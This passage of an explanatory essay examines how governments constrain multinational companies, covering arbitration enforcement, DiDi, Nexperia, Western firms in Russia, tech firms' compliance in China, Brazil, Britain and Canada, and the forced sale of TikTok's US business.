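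Only 39% of the contracts specified where the parties would settle disputes. Of these, 41% named New York (about 16% of all the contracts) and 11% named Delaware. Companies seem to care more about which law applies than about which court hears the dispute, or else they expect to agree on a court later.

New York works to attract this business. Its statutes let parties choose New York law for most commercial contracts worth at least $250,000, and its courts for those worth at least $1 million, even if neither the companies nor the deal has any link to the state. The law firm Hodgson Russ explains that below $250,000, a court may refuse to apply the chosen law if the contract has no real connection to New York. Miller and Eisenberg (2009), in *The Market for Contracts*, describe a robust market for law and courts.

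The 2002 contracts came from companies that report to the US securities regulator, so they are better evidence of choices among American states than of choices among countries. Companies have continued to choose which law governs their contracts, though. *A Short History of the Choice-of-Law Clause* (Coyle, 2019) cites a study that found choice-of-law clauses in 75% of large American public companies' material agreements.

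Such a clause binds the two parties but cannot override a government's rules on safety, competition or privacy. If the scanner maker sells to a hospital in India under New York law, that law determines whether a late delivery breaches the contract, but Indian law still determines whether the hospital may use the scanner on patients.

### From a decision to the money

Suppose the Indian hospital takes the scanners but does not pay the $10 million it owes. Under the contract, disputes go to arbitration in Singapore, where private arbitrators chosen by the parties decide the case. They find for the scanner maker, but they have no police or bailiffs and cannot take the money from the hospital's bank account.

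The New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 states have joined, requires courts to enforce arbitrators' decisions, called awards. If a scanner maker wins an award against a hospital, it can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in any member state where the hospital has property. The court may not rehear the dispute and must enforce the award unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For example, it can refuse if the hospital never received proper notice, the arbitrators decided something outside their mandate, a court in Singapore, where the award was made, has annulled it, or enforcement would violate the enforcing state's public policy. No treaty on ordinary court judgments has nearly as many members, which is one reason companies choose arbitration for foreign deals.

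If the hospital has $9 million in India and $1 million in a London account, the scanner maker can collect the full $10 million only with the help of Indian courts. If those courts refuse on public policy grounds or take too long, the scanner maker can collect only the $1 million in London. The parties could choose to arbitrate in Singapore because its arbitration law is reliable, but the location of the hospital's property determines which courts can enforce the award.

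The Austrian energy company OMV avoided this problem in November 2024 by deducting a €230 million award from its payments for gas that Gazprom delivered to Austria. It had won the award against Gazprom's export company over irregular gas deliveries in Germany. Gazprom stopped the Austrian deliveries within days. A company that owed Gazprom nothing would have needed a court willing to seize Gazprom's assets, and Russian courts were unlikely to do that, even though Russia is a member of the Convention.

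### Factories and patents

Parties to a contract can choose a court in Singapore to hear their disputes, but the owner of a factory in India has to rely on the Indian authorities to protect it. Only the government in control of the territory can reliably remove an intruder, and it can also decide not to.

A company can transfer a patent by signing a document, but the patent still applies only in the territory it was granted for. An American patent does not let its owner stop a factory in Brazil from making and selling the same device there, so the scanner maker needs separate patents for the United States and Brazil and has to sue in each country to enforce them. Europe's unitary patent covers 18 EU states but gives no protection outside them. The patent law of the haven in the royalty scheme could therefore never have stopped anyone from copying the scanners in the large economy.

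### DiDi

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi has a Cayman Islands charter and its head office in Beijing. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, and DiDi, like Alibaba and Baidu, worked around this with an offshore structure (Fortune, 2021). Foreign investors buy shares in an offshore shell, which owns a subsidiary in China in a line of business open to foreigners. That subsidiary has contracts, in place of ownership, with the Chinese companies that hold the restricted licences.

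DiDi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after Chinese officials had warned it to wait. On 2 July China's internet regulator announced a security review. The South China Morning Post reported that app stores removed 26 of DiDi's apps that month. According to TechNode (2022), DiDi told American investors that it could complete the review only if it left the New York Stock Exchange. It left in June 2022, and a month later the regulator fined it 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for violating data and privacy laws.

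The regulator imposed this fine on DiDi Global, the Cayman parent. Webster (2022) translated the regulator's reasons in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. DiDi Global made the final decisions for all its business lines in China, wrote their internal rules and supervised how they applied them, so the regulator treated their violations as the parent's own. It also fined the chairman and the president 1 million yuan each. DiDi accepted its penalty. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) read the decision as confirming that China's privacy law can apply to companies incorporated abroad.

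The offshore charter let foreigners invest in a business they could not have bought directly, but their position depends on Chinese law. DiDi Global's *Form 20-F* for 2025 warns investors that the Cayman company owns no equity in the restricted Chinese companies. If the Chinese government decides that the contracts break its rules, DiDi could have to give up its interests in those operations. Although a Cayman court could rule on who controls the parent company, it could not return the apps to Chinese app stores.

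The case shows that where DiDi was incorporated mattered much less than its home country or its main market. China is both, so it is unclear which of the two mattered more.

### Danone and Carlsberg in Russia

The French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg both had their main markets outside Russia. By July 2023 both were trying to sell their Russian businesses, as many other Western companies had done, and Carlsberg had signed an agreement with a buyer in June. On 16 July President Putin put Danone's Russian business and Carlsberg's Russian brewer, Baltika, under the "temporary management" of the state property agency. A decree from April allowed this for owners from countries that Russia considered unfriendly.

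The parent companies kept formal title to their shares but lost control of the businesses. New managers took over, including a relative of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov at Danone's business. Danone and Carlsberg had well-established courts at home, but those courts could not return a dairy or a brewery inside Russia.

Carlsberg could still cancel the licences under which Baltika brewed Carlsberg's brands, and it did, although it would have needed Russian courts to enforce the cancellation inside Russia. Both parent companies sold their Russian businesses to Russian buyers in 2024. As part of its deal, Carlsberg also took over Baltika's shares in businesses in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. The parents had little bargaining power over the Russian factories because the state could choose who could run them.

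European governments have also taken control of foreign-owned companies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany took over two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, and both Germany and Poland took over gas companies linked to Gazprom (ClickOrlando, 2026). Their reasons and legal procedures were quite different from Russia's. But in each case, the government of the country where the business operated could override the owner's control even though the owner was incorporated abroad.

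### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company headquartered in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. A manager at Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, in southern China, told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments came from there before the dispute. The Netherlands therefore had authority over Nexperia's charter, while China had authority over its owner and much of its production.

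The United States also had influence. In June 2025 American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Wingtech's controlling shareholder Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in office. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) cites court papers for this. On 30 September the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government said technology, money and knowledge were leaving the company improperly.

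Some of Nexperia's own board members went to court the next day, according to the law firm CMS. The Enterprise Chamber, a company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, suspended chief executive Zhang, appointed a temporary director and moved all but one of Wingtech's shares to an administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that a Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares but has lost its majority of votes while the case lasts. The court could do this because Nexperia was Dutch, so a charter gives the state that grants it some power over a company.

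But it could not operate the Dongguan plant. In October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and carmakers around the world rushed to find chips. China lifted the block after President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order in response to China's steps to restore supplies, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The court's measures stayed in force because they were legally separate from the minister's order.

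Nexperia has since split in practice. Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, according to the officials the Dutch court appointed. The rest of the group is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers to replace what those subsidiaries supplied. The Dongguan plant, which used to get wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) from the rest of the group, has resumed work after looking for new sources.

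The lawsuits have also divided between China and Europe. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and members of its management in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, and in August the court there froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) said the freeze did not affect its daily operations. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that on 2 November a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese company from using a Chinese judgment to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights, but only within the EU. The Dutch company is the registered owner of the group's intellectual property worldwide, but while a Dutch court could protect that property in Europe, it could not make a Chinese factory stop using it.

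On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber also ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from the Dongguan case and to let the officials sound out investors about a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, the penalties for not complying could total €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. If Wingtech does not comply, the Dutch court will have to collect the fines from property it can reach, and Wingtech's most obvious property in the Netherlands is its stake in Nexperia.

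The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to sell a majority stake. They also say that returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia's operations at serious risk because of export controls in several large countries. This supports the large-market claim, since returning control would satisfy the owner but could lose the company customers or technology it cannot easily replace. The split has also hurt Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia* (2026) attributes the fall to the dispute.

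### How much choice companies have

Seizures and frozen assets are rare, and three such cases could make companies' legal freedom seem more limited than it is. In ordinary years a company can incorporate in the Cayman Islands, write its contracts under New York law and use arbitrators from Singapore, and all of these choices affect how much it pays and which disputes it wins. A government that wants to sell legal services has to treat companies well, and Delaware rewrote its company law because a few important companies had left.

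Incorporating abroad can even give investors rights against their own state. Russians owned most of Yukos, the oil company that Russia dismantled in the 2000s, through holding companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man. Because these companies were legally foreign, they could bring a claim against Russia under an investment treaty, which Russians who owned the shares directly could not have done. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague awarded the companies about $50 billion. But more than a decade later Russia had not paid, and the companies were still asking courts in other countries to seize Russian state property.

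The choice of charter thus gave the Yukos shareholders a valuable claim but no power to collect it. This supports a narrower version of the legal-order claim. Many states can supply a charter or a set of contract rules, but a company depends on particular states to protect a factory or a market, and some of those states are neither its home nor a large market.

Companies choose where to put their property, and they have the most influence over a government before they build. A government that wants a factory may offer tax relief and promise to send disputes to foreign arbitrators. Once the factory is built, the company has less leverage, and the government may demand better terms. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Companies protect themselves by renting equipment, keeping patents and cash elsewhere, or dividing production between countries. Danone and Carlsberg lost control of their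 Russian factories but kept making yogurt and beer in many other places. DiDi, with most of its business in China, had no comparable protection against a Chinese regulator, and incorporating in a different offshore jurisdiction would not have given it any.

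## Technology firms that complied with large markets, and those that left

A search or social media company may have little in a foreign country besides its users and a sales office, so the government has less to seize than Russia did with Danone's dairies. A government that wants something from such a company usually threatens its access to those users. The company can then obey, withdraw the disputed feature or stop serving the country.

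### Apple in China and X in Brazil

Under Chinese rules that took effect in 2017, Apple had to keep its mainland customers' data in China and let a Chinese company run iCloud, its online storage service. Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, accounted for $44.8 billion of Apple's sales in fiscal 2017, or 19.5% of its revenue. Apple's contractors also assembled most of its iPhones on the mainland. Apple complied, and in February 2018 it handed the mainland service to a company in Guizhou province and began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. The Guizhou company still runs the service, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

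Apple has also removed apps at the Chinese government's request. In 2017 it took down 674 apps for virtual private networks, which people use to get round censorship, and in April 2024 it took down WhatsApp and Threads. The App Store has a separate version for each country, so customers elsewhere kept these apps. Apple kept its Chinese market, and its sales in Greater China were $67 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, or 17% of its revenue. This fits the large-market claim, but Apple also depended on Chinese factories that it could not have replaced quickly, so it is unclear how much of its compliance was due to the customers.

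X, formerly Twitter, at first refused to comply when Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered it to block accounts during an investigation into disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions. When he threatened to arrest X's legal representative in August 2024, the company closed its Brazilian office but went on serving its roughly 20 million users there. Brazilian law requires such companies to have a representative in the country, and on 30 August the judge ordered internet providers to block X.

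The court also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that X's owner, Elon Musk, also controls, and took about $3.3 million from the two companies towards X's fines. Meanwhile, X's rival Bluesky gained more than two million users within days. X then blocked the user accounts as ordered, appointed a representative and finished paying its fines, which came to about $5 million. Brazil restored access on 8 October.

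X could hide the accounts just from users in Brazil, so obeying the order did not affect users elsewhere. The court still had power over the company after it closed its office, partly because X's owner had another business in Brazil.

### Encrypted backups in Britain

In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps encryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read their data even under a court order. The notice reportedly covered customers worldwide.

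Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that February and kept it everywhere else. In Britain, ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, lost the option of end-to-end encryption. Apple told customers that another 15 kinds, such as health data, would still be end-to-end encrypted by default, as would its messaging and video-call services. It also said it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would.

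Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied. Without the optional feature, Apple holds the keys and can hand over a customer's backup in response to a lawful request. The government has therefore obtained much of the access it wanted to new British users' data without Apple building anything. But Apple cannot remotely switch the feature off for people who already had it, and by 19 November 2026 it had not set a deadline for them to do it themselves.

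The US government took Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review of the British demand, and President Trump compared it to what one hears about China. Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued a second that applied only to British users. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, thought the demand was no better for this change. The narrower scope reduced what Apple stood to lose by complying, but the secrecy around the notices makes it hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to the change.

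Apple brought a second complaint against the government in the summer of 2026, according to the British civil liberties group Liberty (2026). On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the notice exists and rejected the government's argument that saying so would damage national security (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

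### News on Facebook in Canada

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay publishers for news on their platforms. Google said it would remove Canadian news from its search results, then agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. Meta blocked news in Canada and pays nothing.

The most likely reason is that losing news would have hurt Google more than Meta. People often use search engines to find news, whereas Meta had said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Canadians' use of Facebook hardly changed in the months after Meta blocked news. According to a Policy Options article (2026) that favours repealing the law, short videos and influencers' commentary have largely replaced reported news on the two Meta platforms.

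In 2021, Meta had used the same tactic in Australia, where it blocked news for about a week and restored it after the government amended a similar law. Canada did not give way as quickly. In January 2026, Osman and Patriquin (2026) reported in *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* that the government had "no intention" of changing the law. Later that month, the Lethbridge Herald's *Ottawa remains open to deal with Meta to restore news to Facebook* (2026) described continuing talks with the company. By then the United States had named the law as a trade irritant.

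Politico reported in November that the two sides had been close to a deal before trade talks between the two countries collapsed in August. According to the summary in BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would have received an exemption in exchange for restoring news, seeking commercial agreements with publishers and funding two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. Politico's report relied on one unnamed official, and the minister would not discuss it.

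Meta's head of policy in Canada says she hopes the trade talks will bring news back to Meta's platforms by the end of the year. Heer sees this as a pressure tactic and notes that Canada has already dropped a tax on digital services (*Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, 2026). The blogger howardalaw objects that Meta would regain news without paying anything under the law, while Google's payments run until 2029 (*Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). The trade union Unifor asked the minister on 2 December to reject any such deal unless Meta pays publishers fairly (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

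Meta has stayed in Canada, where it has about 25 million users, and it accepts other Canadian demands. CTV News' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports that Meta has promised the privacy regulator to communicate better with people locked out of their accounts. This costs Meta little, whereas the news law would have committed it to annual payments and encouraged other countries to pass similar laws.

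### Google and LinkedIn in China

Google opened a censored search site for mainland China in 2006. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked it and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It also said it would no longer censor results, and in March it began sending its mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google handled about a third of searches in China, but analysts put its revenue there at a few hundred million dollars, or 1–2% of its worldwide total.

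Google had run a separate Chinese version for four years before it left, so an inability to split its product can't explain its departure. It lost most of its Chinese users to a local rival, Baidu, and by 2014 China had blocked nearly all its services. Its worldwide revenue still grew by 24% in 2010. Google rejected a large market's terms and did well without it, which counts against a strong version of the large-market claim. However, China was a small market for Google despite the size of its economy.

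Google kept part of its Chinese business, including engineers and staff who sold advertising to Chinese exporters seeking customers abroad. In 2018 journalists revealed that it was developing a censored search app for China. Google ended the project after its employees protested, so they may have restrained the company more than any government did.

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, accepted censorship when it opened a Chinese version in 2014. By 2021 that version had about 54 million members, roughly 7% of LinkedIn's worldwide total. That March, LinkedIn suspended new registrations in China after a regulator reprimanded it for failing to control political content. Later that year, American politicians criticised it for hiding US journalists' profiles from Chinese users. In October it announced that it would close the Chinese network, citing a tougher operating environment and greater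 compliance requirements.

LinkedIn withdrew only partly from China, one activity at a time. It replaced its social network there with a jobs app that had no posts to censor, then closed the app in 2023. It continued to help Chinese companies recruit and advertise abroad, and its owner, Microsoft, still sells software in China. In Russia, LinkedIn refused to store users' data locally, and the country has blocked it since 2016. Apple accepted a similar demand in China.

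### What public disputes leave out

Companies probably resist governments less often than these well-known cases suggest. The cases are well known because the companies and governments quarrelled in public, and a company that quietly complies leaves little or no record. British law generally forbids a company from revealing that it has received a technical capability notice, and officials refused to confirm Apple's for almost two years. If Apple had agreed to comply, its customers might never have heard of the notice.

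Exits can be easy to miss. Few people notice when a small company leaves a country, and lists of departures seldom include companies that never entered, such as AI developers that do not offer their models in some countries.

Threats to leave a market are easy to make, so they are weaker evidence of a company's willingness to leave than the business it actually gives up. In 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over the news law, but it stayed. Meta warned investors in 2022 that a dispute over data transfers might prevent it from offering Facebook and Instagram in Europe, and both are still available there.

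### Western companies in Russia

The foreign companies operating in Russia when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are a much larger sample, and some of them stayed. Few in the sample are technology companies. Western sanctions restricted trade and payments but did not generally require companies to sell their Russian businesses, which left many owners able to choose whether to leave.

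In *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, Evenett and Pisani (2023) looked for confirmed departures among companies based in the EU and G7 countries. The sample was 1,404 companies with 2,405 Russian subsidiaries (University of St. Gallen, 2023). By the end of November 2022, only 8.5% of the companies had divested at least one subsidiary. Other reasonable ways of counting give figures from 5% to 13%.

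Researchers at Yale reported far more departures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* cites their figure of over 1,000 companies that had "curtailed operations" by early 2023. That total could include a company that had suspended sales but still owned its Russian business. Evenett and Pisani argued in IPS Journal that the important question is how far companies have actually pulled out. But their own definition counted a company with five Russian subsidiaries as having divested even if it had got rid of only one.

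Later counts differ just as widely. The Vienna economic research institute wiiw looked at foreign companies two years into the war. The consulting firm Kept, formerly KPMG's Russian business, studied over 300 large companies from countries that Russia calls "unfriendly", and Odessa Journal reported the results. The most recent figures are in the *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026) from the KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics.

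| Source and date | Companies covered | What counts as leaving | Share that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenett and Pisani, November 2022 | 1,404 from the EU and G7 | Divested at least one subsidiary | 8.5% |
| wiiw, early 2024 | Foreign companies generally | Full exit | 9.5% |
| Kept, end of 2024 | Over 300 large ones from "unfriendly" countries | Completed exit | 62% |
| KSE Institute, July 2026 | About 4,300 | Sold or liquidated the business | 13.1% |
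| KSE Institute, July 2026 | The same 4,300 | Sold, liquidated, suspended or announced departure | 45% |
| KSE Institute, July 2026 | 1,646 with known Russian revenue | Sold or liquidated the business | 34% |

The last three rows come from one database. Its full list includes exporters, film companies and sports associations, many of which never had a Russian subsidiary to sell. KSE Institute therefore considers the 1,646 companies with known Russian revenue a better basis for percentages. Kept's figure is higher still, at least partly because it covers only companies that had substantial Russian businesses and came from countries that imposed sanctions.

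Whether suspending business counts as leaving a market depends on what is being asked. A clothing chain that shuts its Russian shops has given up its customers there, even if it still owns the company that rented the premises. This is good evidence that the chain can manage without the market, but it does not show that it can get its money out.

Getting money out of Russia became much harder. The French bank Société Générale lost $3.2 billion when it sold its Russian businesses in 2022 (Fortune, 2022). Russia then required official approval for sales, along with a discount and a payment to the state, and later increased both. Under terms set in October 2024, a company from an "unfriendly" country had to sell for at least 60% below market value, and the state took 35% of the market value. A business worth 100 could therefore sell for at most 40, and the seller kept at most 5 if it bore the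 payment.

Kept counted only 23 exit deals in 2025, according to Russia.Post. KSE Institute recorded 18 departures in the first half of 2026, including the American bank Citigroup, which needed an order signed by President Putin before it could sell. So some companies stayed because leaving had become so expensive, whatever they thought of the market. They were still tied to Russia under the definition of anchoring used here, but the state had created much of that tie after they invested.

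### Which explanations hold up

The six technology cases make it possible to compare what each company risked with what it did.

| Case | Users or revenue at stake | What the government could reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in China | About 20% of revenue | Contractors' factories, shops, staff | Complied |
| X in Brazil | About 20 million users | Bank accounts, including Starlink's | Refused, then complied |
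| Apple in Britain | British revenue not published | Shops, offices, staff | Withdrew encrypted backup |
| Meta in Canada | About 25 million users | Offices, staff | Blocked news |
| Google in China | 1–2% of revenue | Offices, staff | Closed its mainland search site |
| LinkedIn in China | About 54 million members | Offices, staff | Closed its Chinese network |

**Share of revenue.** As the large-market claim predicts, Apple complied in a market that provided a fifth of its revenue, while Google left one that provided 1–2%. The other cases fit the claim less well. X complied to keep fewer users than LinkedIn gave up, although the number of users is a poor guide to revenue. In Russia, the companies that had divested made up 8.5% of those in Evenett and Pisani's study and accounted for 6.5% of the group's pre-tax profit, according to Oman Observer's *Only 8.5% of Western firms have left Russia*.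 More profitable companies may therefore have been slower to leave, but the difference is small.

All six companies could treat one country differently from the rest, which helps explain why their responses had so little effect elsewhere, but not why some stayed and others left. Bradford's condition of non-divisibility did not hold, because the companies could easily keep separate versions of their products. Changes made in a company's home market can also stay there. In August 2026, Meta settled an American lawsuit over teenagers' social media addiction for up to $18 billion and agreed to safety features that include a two-hour daily limit, which only a parent can remove. *New child safety measures Meta pledged in U.S. settlement* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canadian teenagers will not get these features.

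It seems to matter more whether a company can remove the disputed feature and keep its customers. Meta could do that with news more easily than Google could. Apple could withdraw an optional setting in Britain, but Google's Chinese search engine had to show either censored or uncensored results, with no smaller feature to remove.

Evidence from Russia strongly suggests that pressure from home governments affects whether companies leave a market. BOFIT (2023), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found that very few companies from China, Turkey or India, whose governments had not joined the sanctions, had announced plans to leave. But EU companies differed widely by country, even though they faced the same European sanctions. All 20 Finnish companies in Kept's sample left, whereas BOFIT found that about 80% of Greek, Italian and Austrian companies were still in Russia in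 2023. Public opinion at home and differences in industry may each explain some of this gap.

These results support the home-country claim, but not only that claim. A German company that broke sanctions would have risked penalties at home and the loss of customers across Europe and America, who were worth far more to it than the Russian market. In Britain and Canada, the American government instead helped its companies resist the host governments. A home government can therefore weaken a company's ties to a foreign market or improve the terms on which it stays.

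Companies may be less likely to leave a market when their property is hard to move. *Navigating market exits*, a study of announced withdrawals from Russia, found that companies in entertainment, tourism and other consumer-sensitive industries withdrew most often, while two-thirds of those in energy and in metals and mining stayed. An oil company cannot take its wells with it, but it also has fewer shoppers who might boycott it, so property may not explain the whole difference. KSE Institute's totals also fit the property explanation. The companies that had fully left by July 2026 accounted for 42.8% of foreign companies' staff in 2021 but only 31.9% of foreign companies' assets.

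A government can put pressure on a company by threatening to arrest its local staff. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian app stores after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. Russia was a small market for both companies, so revenue alone probably doesn't explain how quickly they gave in. A company can protect its employees by closing its local office, but the government can then require it to appoint a local representative to keep access to the market, as Brazil did with X.

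## Forced sales of foreign-owned apps

Brazil and Britain wanted foreign companies to change what they offered local users. The United States has gone further by demanding that some foreign owners sell their apps. The largest case is TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users. Its owner, ByteDance, has its headquarters in Beijing but, like DiDi, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

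### How the 2024 law works

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024. Its penalties fall mainly on the companies that supply an app to Americans. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2024), the law bars anyone from helping to distribute, maintain or update a banned app by providing certain services inside US borders, mainly app stores and hosting (storing an app's data and delivering it to users). Apple, Google and Oracle have plenty of property in the United States, so the government can fine them without reaching anyone in Beijing. The Supreme Court noted in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that the law regulates ByteDance directly only by making a sale the condition for TikTok to continue.

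The fine is up to $5,000 for each American user, or $850 billion for all 170 million. Suppose an app store earns $5 a year from each TikTok user. If it thinks the yearly chance of paying the full fine is above 0.1%, it expects to lose money by carrying the app. The law can therefore deter companies even when they think a fine is unlikely.

The law names ByteDance and TikTok, and gave them 270 days to complete a sale. The president can add other apps with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controls the company and the app is a significant security threat. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea count as foreign adversaries. In *House Report 118-417*, the U.S. House committee behind the bill said that existing rules had restricted foreign ownership of American broadcasters for more than a century but did not cover apps.

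An app can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that a foreign adversary will no longer control the app and that the app's American business will have no "operational relationship" with its former owner. This rules out any cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm (the software that chooses which videos each user sees) and any agreement to share data. A stake of 20% or more held by owners from an adversary country counts as control.

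### From the first orders to the Supreme Court

President Trump first tried to act without Congress, using emergency economic powers in August 2020 to prohibit transactions with ByteDance. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because the prohibitions went beyond those powers. A second order that month required ByteDance to give up everything it used to run TikTok in the United States. ByteDance challenged it, and in February 2021 an appeals court paused the case so that the Biden administration could look for another solution.

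In a proposal that became known as Project Texas, ByteDance offered to store American users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code (Gordon, 2026, *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*). Oracle was a partner in the plan. Officials decided that leaving ByteDance as the owner was too risky.

On 17 January 2025, two days before the new law's deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. TikTok and a group of its users had argued that the law violated their right to free speech. The court assumed, without deciding, that this right applied, but accepted the government's aim of preventing China, whose laws require ByteDance to assist with intelligence work, from getting data on 170 million people. TikTok also argued that no one could complete a sale within 270 days, so the law amounted to a ban. The government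 did not contest this.

### A year past the deadline

TikTok went offline in the United States on 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. A few hours later Trump, about to take office again, promised an extension, and the service returned for people who already had the app. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores on 13 February, after the new attorney general had written to reassure them.

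Trump postponed enforcement five times. His orders in January and April gave TikTok another 75 days each, orders in June and September gave 90 days each, and an order on 25 September gave 120. The law allows one extension of at most 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that binding agreements for a sale are in place. Brendan Ballou, a lawyer for three people who are challenging the sale, argues in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that Trump never made that certification.

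Postponing enforcement did not fully protect the companies serving TikTok, because a later president could have tried to fine them for that year. The Justice Department told Apple in a letter that the company had not violated the law and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims. The journalist Charlie Savage reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and several others also received letters. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025) calls the reasoning in these letters a radical theory of presidential power, because it would let a president set aside Congress's decisions on foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient.

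### China's veto

ByteDance could not agree to a full sale of TikTok without China's approval. On 28 August 2020, two weeks after Trump's order to sell, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. A company needs permission from the Chinese authorities to transfer such technology abroad, whether by selling or licensing it. ByteDance had developed TikTok's algorithm in China and maintained it there, so the new rule covered the most valuable part of the app.

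A sale of TikTok that included its algorithm needed the consent of both the United States and China. China could block the algorithm's export, and the United States could not force ByteDance to hand it over. But the United States could shut TikTok out of the American market without China's agreement.

China reportedly withheld its consent in April 2025, when a deal was close. Trump had just announced high tariffs on Chinese goods, and ByteDance told the White House that China would not approve the deal until the two countries negotiated over trade. When the sale closed, Trump publicly thanked President Xi for approving it. China has also reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China.

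### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. It created TikTok USDS Joint Venture, in which Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX own 15% each. ByteDance owns 19.9%, just below the legal limit. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, so they and ByteDance together own about half. However, many of those investors are American, and the limit applies only to owners from adversary countries.

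The closing announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, and Gordon's article describe the division of work as follows.

| Part of the American business | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Storing users' data | Joint venture, on Oracle's US servers |
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm | Joint venture, with American users' data |
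| Reviewing the source code | Joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Deciding which content to remove | Joint venture |
| Owning the original algorithm | ByteDance |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | ByteDance's American companies |
| Connecting the app with TikTok in other countries | ByteDance's American companies |

Shou Chew, the head of TikTok's worldwide business, has one of the joint venture's seven board seats. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations* reports that some American employees moved to a separate company that ByteDance still owns.

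Vice President JD Vance valued the deal at about $14 billion. Gordon considers this surprisingly low for an app with so many American users, and suggests that the joint venture's limited role may explain it. Ballou's clients allege that Trump rejected a bid $6 billion higher because the rival bidders, unlike the winners, had not enriched him.

ByteDance may also collect a fee for licensing the algorithm, possibly as much as half of the joint venture's profit, according to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites. If the joint venture earned 100 before a fee of that size, ByteDance would receive 50 from the fee and about 10 from its 19.9% stake in the remaining profit, for a total of about 60. The fee resembles the scanner maker's royalty scheme. It is unconfirmed, and the calculation leaves out whatever ByteDance earns from the advertising and e-commerce it still manages.

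### Disputes over the terms

The licence is hard to reconcile with the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that supported the law in court, thinks the licence exposes the joint venture to significant legal risk. The foundation also notes that earlier attempts to audit TikTok stalled because there was so much code to check.

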